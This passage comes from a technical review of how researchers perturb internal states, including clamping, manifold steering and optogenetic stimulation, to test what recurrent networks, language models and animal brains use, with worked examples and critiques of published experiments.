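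One direction was too few for motion or colour, so Saha and colleagues searched for larger groups of directions that carried enough information for one judgement. Removing a group of 15 for motion cut accuracy by about 39% on motion trials but by less than 4% on colour trials. Removing a corresponding group for colour did the reverse. This is hard to attribute to general damage, because each removal largely spared the other judgement. Random groupings with the same amount of stretching barely separated the two judgements.

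Removing everything outside the two groups also lowered accuracy on motion and colour trials, from 87% to about 72%. This remainder may contain information that both judgements share, or further copies of information in the two groups. A single necessity test can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Clamping the recurrence and the output separately

In the low-dimensional activity clamp, the altered state feeds into both the output layers, which determine the action, and the recurrent weights, which determine the next state. The experiments by Hawes and Nolan therefore can't show whether component 6 matters because the output layers read it directly or because it influences later activity. The same ambiguity applies to the location components.

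A split clamp would separate the two routes. With h for the unaltered state and h′ for the clamped one, an output-only clamp uses

action(t) from h′(t), and h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t+1))

The output layers see the clamped value, but the network's memory continues from the unaltered state. A recurrence-only clamp does the opposite:

action(t) from h(t), and h(t+1) = f(W h′(t) + U x(t+1))

In the recurrence-only version, the clamp still indirectly changes the coordinate that the output layers were supposed to receive unaltered. Suppose the experimenter clamps the location at 40 for the recurrent weights alone. The network carries this value forward, so its next state represents a location just past 40, and the output layers receive that instead of the agent's true location.

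To prevent this, the experimenter can run a second, unclamped copy of the network on the same inputs. At each step, the output layers receive the first network's state, but with the clamped component replaced by its value in the copy. They therefore receive a normal value for that component, along with any changes the clamp has caused in the other components.

For component 6, this gives four conditions:

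| Value sent to the recurrent weights | Value sent to the output layers | What a large fall in reward would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | There is a fault in the procedure, since nothing has changed |
| Normal | Clamped | The output layers depend directly on component 6 |
| Clamped | Normal | Component 6 affects later activity that the agent needs |
| Clamped | Clamped | At least one route matters, as in the original experiment |

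If both single clamps cause a large fall, the agent needs both routes. If neither does but the joint clamp causes a fall, each route can compensate for the loss of the other. The experimenter should also measure the decoded location. If an output-only clamp on component 6 ruins stopping while the network still tracks its location, the component probably helps turn location into action.

Even an output-only clamp affects later states, because a different action changes the agent's next speed signal. It makes sense to repeat each condition with inputs replayed from an unclamped trial and measure the stop and go values instead of the agent's path. Any remaining change in the state must then come from the recurrent weights.

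The two separate effects need not add up to the joint effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse this problem in transformers, the networks behind most language models. They show that the total effect of a change is the effect through one component, plus the effect through the routes that bypass it, plus an interaction. For the split clamp, the last term is

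interaction = joint effect − output-only effect − recurrence-only effect

Suppose the output-only clamp lowers reward by 60 percentage points, the recurrence-only clamp by 50 and the joint clamp by 93. The interaction is 93 − (60 + 50) = −17 points, because the two clamps cause some of the same damage. The interaction would be zero if everything after the clamp were linear, but it need not be here because the agent has nonlinear units and a winner-takes-all choice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that effects also failed to add up in the language model GPT-2. Replacing the activity of all 144 of its attention heads, the parts that move information between words, had less effect than replacing only the 26 in a known circuit.

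### What the leading components miss

Hawes and Nolan did separate the two routes for individual neurons. They silenced one neuron's output to the rest of the recurrent network but left its connections to the output layers intact. They then measured how far the agent's most likely stopping location shifted along the track, which they call the neuron's displacement score. All runs used the same prepared inputs at a constant speed, so changes in the agent's movement could not affect the result.

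Neurons that contributed similarly to the leading components often had very different displacement scores, so an experimenter can't identify the most influential neurons from their contributions to the manifold. Scaling the activity of eight neurons with high scores, under 2% of the network, shifted the first stop predictably along the track. When the experimenters instead chose neurons by their contribution to a component, they had to alter more neurons. Hawes and Nolan conclude from this that manifold-level explanations are incomplete, even though the leading components direct stopping.

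The recurrent weights provide another reason. Hawes and Nolan split the weight matrix into 512 modes, each of which drives activity along a single direction. The two strongest modes produce most of the activity in components 1 and 2, and so form the core of the location memory. A network rebuilt from the five strongest modes still collected more than 75% of its rewards at the training speeds, but at least 224 modes were needed to collect more than 99%.

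The weaker modes help correct errors. When the speed signal suddenly changed, the full network overshot or undershot its new location, then corrected the error on the next step. If the experimenters cut the network down to its two strongest modes before that step, the error remained. In a test at half the usual speed, the network earned no rewards without a cue after they removed the weak inputs from later modes to either of the two strongest modes.

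The agent can manage with 15 components of activity but needs 224 modes of wiring. Both can be true because many weak modes can each add a little activity within the same 15 components. Low-dimensional activity therefore doesn't imply simple wiring, and the clamp shows which activity the agent needs but not which connections produce it.

### Transplanting part of a state

An experiment can also test sufficiency and necessity without a clamp. The recurrent agents in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, described earlier, received an altered state once, at the start of an episode, and then ran freely.

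These agents had to find a goal in a ten-by-ten maze while seeing only the nine squares around them. Whenever an agent reached the goal, the experimenters returned it to the start without changing its recurrent state. Over several attempts, the agent settled on an efficient route, and its state came to follow the same loop on each attempt. A state from this loop should therefore contain what the agent had learned about the maze.

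The experimenters took the saved state from such a loop and either kept or randomised the dimensions that correlated most strongly with the shape of the agent's route. The agent settled on a route in about 50 steps when they kept these dimensions, and in about 250 steps when they randomised them.

This resembles the test in which Hawes and Nolan let only a few components vary. However, the maze experiment selected dimensions by their correlation with behaviour rather than by variance, so it was less likely to overlook a small but relevant one. It also changed the state only once, so a null result is weaker evidence. The researchers conclude that the uncorrelated dimensions are causally irrelevant to the task, but the randomised values may have recovered before they mattered. The same study found that the recurrent dynamics around a settled loop shrink small disturbances, and the new observations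 the agent receives at every step could also help correct the state. Clamping the uncorrelated dimensions throughout the episode would better test whether the agent can do without them.

The difference between 50 and 250 steps does not show that the agent follows the route that the correlated dimensions encode. To test that, an experimenter could save states from two routes through the same maze, then copy the correlated dimensions from one state into the other. If the agent uses these dimensions to guide its route, it should follow the route they came from.

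## Steering along a curved manifold

Most perturbations described so far move the state in a straight line, which takes it off a curved manifold unless the move is small. To move the state far and keep it on the manifold, the experimenter has to steer along the curve.

### Why a straight push leaves a circle

Suppose a network stores an angle z as the state g(z) = (cos z, sin z), a point on a circle of radius 1. As with the compass headings earlier, the midpoint between opposite states, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), is the circle's centre, which encodes no angle.

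The problem is smaller for states that are closer together. If two states are θ degrees apart, their midpoint is cos(θ/2) from the centre, which is 0.97 for a separation of 30 degrees and 0.71 for 90 degrees.

The decoded angle also changes unevenly along a straight path. On a path from 0 to 170 degrees, it is about 5 degrees after a quarter of the distance, 85 degrees at the midpoint and 165 degrees after three quarters. An experimenter who pushed the state in equal steps would see almost no effect and then a sudden jump. They could easily mistake the jump for a boundary between two attractors' basins, even though the network stores every angle equally well.

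A ring attractor with many units represents an angle as the position of a bump of activity. Averaging the states for two opposite headings gives two bumps of half the height, which the network may never produce. Natural steering slides a single bump around the ring. *A Spiking Ring-Attractor Architecture for Representation and Control of Revolute Robot Joints* (2026) describes controlling a robot's joint this way. If the ring is perfectly symmetric, every position is equally stable, so the bump should stay where the experimenter puts it.

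### Changing the coordinate and mapping back

To steer along a curve, the experimenter needs a function e that converts a state to its coordinate and a function g that converts a coordinate to a state. The simplest method replaces the state with g(e(h) + α), where α is the desired change, but this discards everything about the state that the curve doesn't capture. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, adds only the difference between two points on the curve:

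h′ = h + g(e(h) + α) − g(e(h))

If the curve is a straight line, g(z) = c + zw, the difference is αw wherever the state starts, so the method reduces to ordinary steering along a fixed direction. On the circle, a turn of 90 degrees adds (−1, 1) to the state at 0 degrees but (−1, −1) to the state at 90 degrees, so no single vector can turn every state by the same angle.

The formula is exact only for states on the curve. For the same turn, it moves a state slightly outside the circle from (1.1, 0) to (0.1, 1), a rotation of about 84 degrees instead of 90. The error is small here, but it grows with distance from the curve.

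The ratio of the distance along the manifold to the straight-line distance gives a quick check of whether curvature matters. On the circle, this ratio is 1.05 for states 60 degrees apart and 1.57 for opposite states. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers language models between personas, found that straight and curved paths nearly coincide for pairs with a low ratio.

### Prior expectation as curvature

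Sohn, Narain and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Computation through Cortical Latent Dynamics*, studied a case where the manifold's curvature may perform part of the computation. Two monkeys saw two flashes, Ready and Set, and then had to wait for the same interval before moving their eyes or a joystick. The interval was between 480 and 800 milliseconds in some blocks of trials and between 800 and 1,200 in others, and a cue indicated which range applied.

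The monkeys' responses were biased toward the middle of the current range. After the same 800-millisecond interval, they responded earlier in the short condition than in the long one. This bias is sensible for an animal with an imprecise sense of time, and it matches a Bayesian model that combines the measured interval with the expected range. The model's best estimate is an S-shaped function of the measured interval, changing quickly in the middle of the range and slowly near the ends.

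In recordings from the monkeys' frontal cortex, activity followed a curved path during the period when Set could arrive. Sohn and colleagues drew a straight line, the encoding axis, from the state for the shortest interval to the state for the longest, and projected the path onto it. Plotted against time, the projection is S-shaped. If the path were a half circle, for example, five equally spaced points on it would project to −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1. The gaps are 0.71 in the middle and 0.29 at the ends, so equal steps in time produce smaller steps along the axis near the ends of the range.

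The projections of the recorded activity fitted the Bayesian estimates with an R² above 0.99, and projections onto random axes did not produce the S-shape. When the state was further along the axis, activity after Set was slower, and slower activity went with a later response. This evidence is correlational, since nobody could set the activity of so many neurons at once.

Sohn and colleagues therefore trained recurrent networks of 200 units on the same task. Training often failed, and only 40% of the networks developed the Bayesian bias, but every network that did also developed the curved manifold. The researchers then paused a network 20 milliseconds before Set, moved its state along the encoding axis, let it settle for 10 milliseconds and delivered Set 10 milliseconds later. They made three kinds of change:

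- **No change in meaning.** As a control, they replaced the state with the one expected for the same interval. This had no appreciable effect on behaviour, so the procedure itself did little harm.
- **Compression.** They moved the states 40% or 80% of the way toward the state for the middle interval. Responses became more biased toward the middle, and the effect was larger at 80%.
- **Translation.** They shifted all the states by 20% in one direction or the other along the axis. Responses became longer or shorter overall, depending on the direction.

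This is good evidence that the networks use the coordinate. Compression should lengthen the response to short intervals and shorten the response to long ones, while translation should shift every response in the same direction. General damage would probably not produce both patterns.

The evidence that curvature causes the bias is weaker. If position on the axis determines the response, pulling the positions together will pull the responses together, even if the original path was straight. A more direct test would space the states evenly along the axis to remove the effect of the curvature. If curvature causes the bias, the responses should then lose their S-shape.

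The networks also could not tolerate large shifts toward shorter intervals, below 400 milliseconds in the short condition and 800 in the long one. According to Sohn and colleagues, these shifts moved the state to a region where the curved manifold no longer governed the dynamics. An experimenter can calculate a state any distance along a straight axis, but the network may have no normal way of responding to it.

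### Curved and straight paths in a language model

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path directly in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages.

They fitted the activation manifold by averaging the model's internal activity for each correct answer, in the space of the first 64 principal components, and drawing a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted the behaviour manifold in much the same way, using the probabilities the model gave each possible answer. For weekdays, both curves were loops with the days in order. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the activations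 had lower correlations with distances along the behaviour manifold, 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

They then steered the model from one answer to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday, through 50 points along either the curve or a straight line. At each point they replaced the activity, ran the rest of the model's computation and recorded the output probabilities. Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any single day.

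The table shows how far the outputs were from the behaviour manifold, added up over each path. Lower numbers mean more natural outputs.

| Answers | Path along the manifold | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two methods replaced different amounts of activity. Steering along the manifold changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the original activity, while straight steering overwrote everything. Some of the difference in results may come from the activity that straight steering erased. A straight path within the same 64 components would have been a better control.

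A second experiment largely avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the behaviour manifold and searched for activations that would produce it, changing only the first 32 components. The search started from a straight line, but the solution bent toward the activation manifold. For weekdays, the activation manifold accounted for 77% of the variation in the solution, compared with 42% for a straight path. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%, so the match was only partial.

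Interpretability company Goodfire's account of the work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, points out that the two geometries did not have to match, so a smooth path through the activations could have produced messy changes in the output. The ordered sequence of days is therefore a prediction that could have failed, which makes it stronger evidence of use than turning Tuesday into Friday. Both kinds of path lead to an average state for Friday, so testing only the endpoints could have missed the difference.

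The method also worked in two dimensions. When the model learned an arbitrary arrangement of words on a five-by-five grid from its prompt, steering along one coordinate changed the row and left the column mostly unchanged, and steering along the other did the reverse.

For letters, ages and the grid, Wurgaft and colleagues used the known order or arrangement of the answers to define the coordinates. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns coordinates without such labels, in a space where the shortest paths along the manifold become straight lines. This could help with concepts that have no obvious order.

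### What carries over to a recurrent state

The experimenters changed the activity of Llama, a transformer, at one word position and read its next word. They also tested a recurrent network that predicts the next video frame of a car in a valley, but they changed the output of its image encoder, which feeds into the recurrent units, not the recurrent state itself.

When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the manifold, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill. When they steered along a straight path, the car was blurred or in an ambiguous place, and then jumped to the end. The frames are better evidence than the accompanying probabilities of the car's positions, because the researchers calculated those directly from the encoder's output. The probabilities would follow the encoder's geometry even if that geometry had no effect on the recurrent units.

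The geometry of the method also applies to a recurrent state, but edits need more careful timing because each one also changes later steps. If a ring attractor holds its value, turning the state by 10 degrees at each of nine steps turns it by 90 degrees in total. To give the track-running agent a constant error of 10 units, the experimenter should shift the location coordinate once and let the network continue. Adding 10 units at every step would soon push the coordinate past the end of the track.

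A recurrent state also contains other information that the next step needs, such as the agent's speed. Suppose the experimenter fits a curve to the agent's average state at each location. Replacing the current state with a point on this curve gives the agent the right location but an average speed, so its location will be wrong after the next update. Adding the difference between two points on the curve to the current state preserves the speed if the curves for different speeds are parallel. If they aren't, it makes more sense to fit a surface with location and speed as separate coordinates and hold speed fixed.

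Small errors in the fitted curve can also push the edited state slightly off the manifold, and in a network with non-normal dynamics, this displacement may grow before it settles. The experimenter should therefore keep measuring the state's distance from the manifold for several steps after the edit and compare its path with one that starts naturally from the same coordinate.

### How much curvature it takes

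In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the curvature directly. They generated artificial data on patches of a sphere embedded in 512 dimensions, and increased the curvature by reducing the sphere's radius, which was 10/κ, with κ ranging from 0.1 to 20. Their method maps the data into a space where curved structure becomes straighter, takes a straight step there and approximately maps the result back. It then restores the part of the original activity that the map did not capture.

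Below a κ of about 2, straight and curved steering performed similarly. Above about 8, straight steering deteriorated badly, and the gap widened as the push got stronger. The geometry of a circle explains why. A push of length 1 along a tangent ends 0.41 away from a circle of radius 1, as calculated earlier, but only 0.10 away from a circle of radius 5, so the effect depends on the length of the push relative to the radius.

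The comparison's one weakness is that equal settings for the two methods don't perturb the network state equally strongly, because a step of a given size in the transformed space doesn't always produce the same change in the original space.

The results on real language models were mixed. Raval and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, on four behaviours in multiple-choice questions and four traits in open-ended answers. Curved steering had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons on the multiple-choice questions. For example, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers from Llama by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. On the open-ended answers, straight steering did better in four of eight comparisons and tied in one. It increased Llama's rudeness score by 86 points out of 100, compared with 26 for curved steering.

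They attribute the advantage to curvature, citing the ratio of distance along the manifold to straight-line distance. But they measured the straight-line distance between compressed codes for the activations, not between the activations themselves. If the map from codes to activations stretched everything threefold, the ratio would be 3 for a perfectly flat manifold. The artificial data therefore provide much better evidence than the language models that curvature matters.

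### Sequences stored by magnitude

A curve is only one alternative to a straight direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a case where an experimenter using only linear interventions would have missed the concept entirely. They trained GRUs, a type of gated recurrent network, to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, and those with 128 or more did so almost every time.

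The state at the end of the input has to contain the whole sequence. The researchers first guessed that each position has its own linear subspace, so that replacing the activity in one subspace would change one symbol. They trained a method to find these subspaces, swapped their contents between sequences and let the network run. When this failed on smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols.

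Both methods failed on the smallest networks, which store the position of a symbol in the size of its pattern. A simple version of this code stores the symbols a, b and c as

h = a + 0.4b + 0.16c

where a, b and c are vectors. The largest term determines the first output. The network then receives that output as its next input and subtracts the corresponding term, which leaves b as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network removes one layer at a time.

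No linear subspace contains "the second symbol" in this code, because the vector b has the same direction in every position and only its size changes. Someone who knows that the scale in the second position is 0.4 can still replace b with d there by adding 0.4(d − b).

The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended sequence.

| Units in the network | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Scaled difference |
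|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Two controls support this explanation. When the researchers fixed the terms that set how scale varies with position, instead of learning them, accuracy in the 64-unit networks fell to 21%. They also trained networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs during recall, so they could not peel off the layers. Swapping the subspaces for pairs worked 95% of the time in these networks, so small size alone does not explain why the linear method fails.

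In the largest networks, interventions using scaled differences work well, but so do interventions on linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that scaled differences can approximate the way these networks store positions. A successful intervention therefore shows that a description can be used to control the network, but doesn't show that it is the only correct description.

In 2025 it was still unclear how far such codes extend beyond small networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) noted that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The weekday loop doesn't clearly settle the question, because it is close to a circle in two principal components. An experimenter can swap both components between two natural states without knowing the curve's shape, though the shape matters for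 reaching the values in between.

More recent work suggests a common description for many of these codes. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied GRUs that reverse lists, as well as other small networks and large language models. They approximated each network's encoding by combining a vector for every item with a vector for its position, summing the results and applying one linear transformation. Replacing a network's own encoding with this approximation changed its behaviour little. They could also edit the encoding of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

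The simple onion code fits this description if the position "vectors" are the numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16. McCoy and colleagues explain that a linear operation can recover each item exactly when the position vectors are linearly independent, which three single numbers never are. On this view, the small GRUs combine symbols and positions in much the same way as other networks, but compress the positions so far that no linear operation can separate them.

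### What a failed linear intervention rules out

A linear intervention tests both the assumption that the network uses the concept and the assumption that the concept varies along the chosen direction or within the chosen subspace. If behaviour doesn't change as predicted, either assumption could be wrong. The 64-unit GRUs used the order of the symbols, since they repeated 97% of the sequences perfectly, yet the linear interventions almost never worked on them.

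The same explanation could apply to other null results. For example, linear decoders may only partly capture how the recurrent model that solves Sudoku stores facts such as rule violations. In that case, removing the decoders' directions would have left some of the information in the network's state.

To test the two assumptions separately, the experimenter can first check whether the push gave the concept its intended value and left the network in a natural state. If it did neither, the null result is little evidence about whether the network uses the concept. The experimenter can then copy a larger part of the state from a trial in which the concept naturally has the target value. If this changes behaviour as predicted but the straight push does not, the assumed geometry is probably wrong.

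The experimenter can then try a curved or scaled intervention, but should fit it to natural activity and stop adjusting it before testing its effect on behaviour. Otherwise, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns, an experimenter with a flexible enough map may find structure almost anywhere. A good test is to leave out some values when fitting the curve. For weekdays, the experimenter could fit the curve without Thursday, then steer halfway from Wednesday to Friday and check whether the model answers "Thursday".

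## Perturbation tests in living brain circuits

In a living brain, an experimenter can only excite or silence some neurons, record a few hundred, and infer what happened to the rest. These experiments are still worth doing because a brain may solve a task differently from a network trained on the same task.

### Three accounts of motor cortex

During a reach, activity in a monkey's motor cortex occupies only a few dimensions. O’Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, describe three kinds of circuit that could explain this:

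- **A reservoir** can produce patterns in many dimensions, and a simple task happens to use only a few of them.
- **A subspace-structured circuit** has a few dimensions in which activity determines its own future course. Activity in the other dimensions has little effect on what follows.
- **A path-following circuit** doesn't generate the pattern itself. Other areas, such as the cerebellum and the thalamus, drive its state along a set path.

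All three are consistent with normal recordings, but they predict different responses to a push.

| Circuit | Push in a random direction | Push within the few dimensions that matter for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | Long, complex response | Long, complex response |
| Subspace-structured | Fast decay | Long response that follows the task's normal dynamics |
| Path-following | Fast decay | Fast decay |

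A random push can therefore rule out a reservoir, but it can't distinguish the other two. Distinguishing them requires a push inside the subspace, which is difficult when nobody knows in advance where the subspace is.

### A large push that did not change the reach

O'Shea and colleagues first used optogenetics, which makes neurons light-sensitive so that a laser can excite them. They targeted excitatory neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys that had learned to wait for a signal and then reach for one of four targets. On randomly chosen trials, they turned the laser on for 200 milliseconds at one of several moments, from before the trial to the start of the movement.

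The light displaced the neural state by more than the greatest distance between any two states that the recorded neurons visited on normal trials. The displacement also had a larger component along the leading principal components of normal activity than a random displacement would have. Yet it decayed rapidly once the laser turned off, and the hand followed its usual path at its usual speed. The only effect on behaviour was a modest delay in starting the reach when the light hit premotor cortex at the go signal.

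The displacement was almost the same for every reach direction and every moment of stimulation, so it preserved the differences between the states for different reaches. For example, if the states for a left and a right reach were 10 units apart before the pulse, they were still about 10 units apart during it.

The fast decay is evidence against a reservoir, because random pushes to excitatory cells in a model reservoir had long-lasting effects. However, the experiment stimulated only four sites, so it tested few directions. The argument depends on a reservoir being sensitive to most directions, in which case even a few pushes should have included some in sensitive directions.

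### Where activity varies and where it has lasting effects

The result is puzzling because much of the push lay along directions in which activity normally varies slowly. When O'Shea and colleagues fitted a standard linear model to normal trials, it predicted that the displacement would fade slowly too. They resolve this by separating two spaces that researchers usually assume to be the same:

- **The task activity space** contains the directions in which activity varies most during the task. Principal component analysis finds it, and here it had 16 to 18 dimensions.
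- **The task dynamics space** contains the directions in which activity shapes the later course of the task-related activity.

When the dynamics are non-normal, natural activity spreads along the right eigenvectors, but the lasting effect of a perturbation depends on the left eigenvectors, which point in different directions. O'Shea and colleagues argue that cortical dynamics are non-normal because cortex contains separate excitatory and inhibitory cells whose effects nearly balance.

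A network with three units shows how this works. Unit m holds a memory, e is excitatory and i is inhibitory:

m(t+1) = m(t)

e(t+1) = 5e(t) − 5i(t) + m(t)

i(t+1) = 5e(t) − 5i(t)

When m is 1, the network settles at e = 6 and i = 5, and when m is 2, both values double. Natural states therefore lie along the direction (1, 6, 5), and more than 98% of the variance is in e and i. The table shows how a network at rest at (1, 6, 5) responds to three different pushes.

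| Push | State after the push | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to e | (1, 7, 5) | (1, 11, 10) | (1, 6, 5) |
| Add 5 to both e and i | (1, 11, 10) | (1, 6, 5) | (1, 6, 5) |
| Add 1 to m | (2, 6, 5) | (2, 7, 5) | (2, 12, 10) |

Exciting e alone briefly raises both e and i by 5. Their effects then cancel, and the network returns to its earlier state. Only perturbing m has a lasting effect, although m accounts for less than 2% of the variance. The task dynamics space here is the m axis, while e and i dominate the task activity space.

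In the middle row, a push that raises e and i equally is only about 9 degrees from the direction of natural activity, so an experimenter could easily mistake it for a move along the manifold. But it vanishes in one step because it lacks the small component along m.

O'Shea and colleagues fitted a model with 1,500 to 2,500 units to their recordings, and it works in much the same way. Each unit is either excitatory or inhibitory, and excitation and inhibition balance. They picked a random subspace with one dimension for every hundred units, and required future activity in that subspace to depend only on current activity there. They then fitted the weights to trials without stimulation.

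They imitated the laser by exciting random subsets of the excitatory units. The network amplified this input into a pattern in which excitatory and inhibitory activity rose together. The balance between excitation and inhibition then cancelled most of this pattern. The remainder pointed in a roughly random direction, so only about a tenth of its length lay in the task dynamics space.

Ordinary inputs also make the model's excitatory and inhibitory units rise together, so this joint rise is part of the model's normal activity. This explains why the laser's effect overlapped with the task activity space without disturbing the task. The fast decay is a real prediction, since the researchers had not fitted the weights to any stimulated trials. The close match to individual neurons is less impressive, because they fitted a new mapping from model units to recorded neurons on some of the stimulated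 trials and tested it on the others.

Just before a movement, motor cortex shows a large change in activity that is nearly the same whatever the movement, and some researchers think this change triggers the movement. The laser produced a similar change but did not trigger a movement. Based on the model, O'Shea and colleagues propose that the natural change is partly a by-product, which balanced circuits amplify whenever a strong input arrives.

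### Electrical stimulation and the deflected hand

To distinguish a subspace-structured circuit from a path-following one, O'Shea and colleagues needed a perturbation that reached the task dynamics space. They reasoned that a stimulus able to change the movement probably reaches that space, so they chose electrical stimulation, which has long been known to move the arm. They stimulated two other monkeys during the same task, in 21 sessions with different currents and electrode positions.

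In some sessions, mainly those with the electrode in primary motor cortex, stimulation during the reach visibly deflected the hand. The current displaced the state much as the laser had, but it often pulled the states for different reaches closer together too. O'Shea and colleagues measured this with a contraction factor, the variance among the states with stimulation divided by the variance without it. A factor of 1 means no contraction, and 0 means all the states coincide. If every distance between states shrinks to 80% of normal, the factor is 0.64.

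If the differences between reaches are stored in the task dynamics space, contraction must affect that space, even though the experimenters did not aim the current at it. Across 12 primary motor cortex datasets, 11 using electrical stimulation and one using light, greater contraction was associated with a larger change in hand velocity (R² = 0.63). The length of the displacement did not predict the effect on the hand. In premotor cortex, the relation between contraction and behaviour was weaker and not statistically significant.

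O'Shea and colleagues conclude that stimulation changes a reach only to the extent that it changes the state within the task dynamics space. The correlation fits this claim but doesn't establish it, because they randomised which trials had stimulation, not how much contraction it caused. Current and electrode position varied between sessions, and either could affect contraction and the hand by separate routes. For instance, a current that reaches more axons might both disturb local activity and send signals directly to the spinal cord. However, displacement length predicted nothing, so it is unlikely that every effect simply grows with stimulus strength.

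The activity after stimulation ended provides better evidence about the dynamics. The contraction lasted for hundreds of milliseconds, which should not happen in a path-following circuit. The researchers took the part of the response that differed between reaches at the end of stimulation and used their model to predict how it would change over the next 200 milliseconds. In most datasets the prediction correlated strongly with the recordings, and it did better than predictions from versions of the model with the same time constants but scrambled dynamics. The model had never been fitted to stimulated trials, so the dynamics of normal reaches seem to hold in states far from the normal paths.

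A path-following account could still be partly right despite this. Electrical current also excites axons arriving from the thalamus, so it might have disturbed the source of the path as well as the cortex. O'Shea and colleagues say that the dynamics they measured probably arise from motor cortex and thalamus together.

### Pushing along a line attractor with light

With holographic stimulation, an experimenter can excite chosen neurons individually. A shaped laser beam lights up several selected cells at once while a microscope records activity in them and their neighbours. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* to test for a line attractor in a part of the mouse hypothalamus involved in aggression.

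*An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found slow activity in this part of the hypothalamus that tracked the intensity of an aggressive encounter. The activity might have arisen within the area or been a copy of slow input from elsewhere. Distinguishing these possibilities requires perturbing the activity, but the microscope requires the mouse's head to be fixed, and a mouse in that position can't fight.

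Vinograd and colleagues therefore let the mice watch other mice fight. In freely moving mice, they had found that about 70% of the neurons contributing to the line attractor were the same whether the animal was fighting or watching. They fitted a dynamical model to each head-fixed mouse's activity as it watched. The model had a slow dimension, x₁, that built up and persisted, and a faster dimension, x₂, that responded when an intruder arrived. They then removed the other mice and stimulated the five neurons that contributed most to one dimension or the other, choosing only neurons that responded reliably to light. Each pulse lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

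Stimulating x₁ neurons raised activity along x₁ with each pulse, and the activity decayed too slowly to return to its starting level before the next one. A line attractor should respond to repeated inputs this way. Stimulating x₂ neurons raised activity along x₂ briefly before it fell back to baseline. Stimulating neurons that belonged to neither dimension had no effect along either.

The most informative test combined the two perturbations. The researchers first moved the state along x₁ and then pushed it along x₂. The state returned to its new position on x₁ rather than to the original baseline. A single point attractor would have drawn it back to baseline, so this result favours a line attractor.

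Vinograd and colleagues call the x₂ push off-manifold, meaning off the line attractor. The push may still be on the activity manifold as defined here, because x₂ also changes naturally when an intruder arrives. The experiment shows that the state returns to the line, but not what happens after a push to a state the circuit never visits.

The activity along x₁ also levelled off after the third pulse. A slow leak would explain only part of this. With a time constant of 100 seconds (the measured range is about 50 to 200), around 80% of the activity would remain when the next pulse began, so the peaks would keep growing, to 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0 times the size of the first. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that the line has an end, although the neurons may also have responded less to later pulses.

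To test whether the persistence came from individual cells or from the connections between them, the researchers looked only at x₁ neurons they had not targeted, and excluded any within 50 micrometres of a target in case stray light had reached them. These neurons also built up activity from pulse to pulse. When the researchers stimulated one x₁ neuron at a time, about 36% of the other x₁ neurons they tested responded more strongly than any x₂ neuron did. So the connections within the area contribute to the persistence, although the experiment doesn't rule out loops through other areas.

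In simulations, connections this dense could produce such slow decay only if their effects lasted about 20 seconds, far longer than the effects of ordinary fast synapses. Vinograd and colleagues suspect that slower chemical signals such as neuropeptides are involved.

None of this shows that the mouse uses the coordinate. Stimulating either group of neurons caused no obvious change in the behaviour of the mice, but they were head-fixed and could do little. The link to aggression rests on correlations. Across eight mice, stronger connections among x₁ neurons correlated with slower decay (r² = 0.87), and in earlier work with freely moving mice, slower decay correlated with more aggression. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that stronger connections may therefore make a mouse more aggressive, but this inference combines results from different animals in different settings. Other experiments had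 triggered aggression by reactivating neurons that were active while a mouse watched a fight, but the experimenters had not selected those neurons for their place in the line attractor.

Stimulating x₁ neurons in a mouse that is free to attack would test whether the brain uses x₁. If x₁ drives aggression, two pulses should make attacks more likely than one, and the effect should last for a minute or more after the light goes off. Stimulating x₂ neurons with the same strength should have no lasting effect.

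### When the other hemisphere restores the state

A displaced state can also recover because another area holds a copy of the information. The clearest case is the mouse premotor experiment that Jazayeri and Afraz use as a warning about null results. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice that felt a touch, waited through a delay and then licked left or right. They used light to silence premotor cortex during the delay, while the mice were holding their plans.

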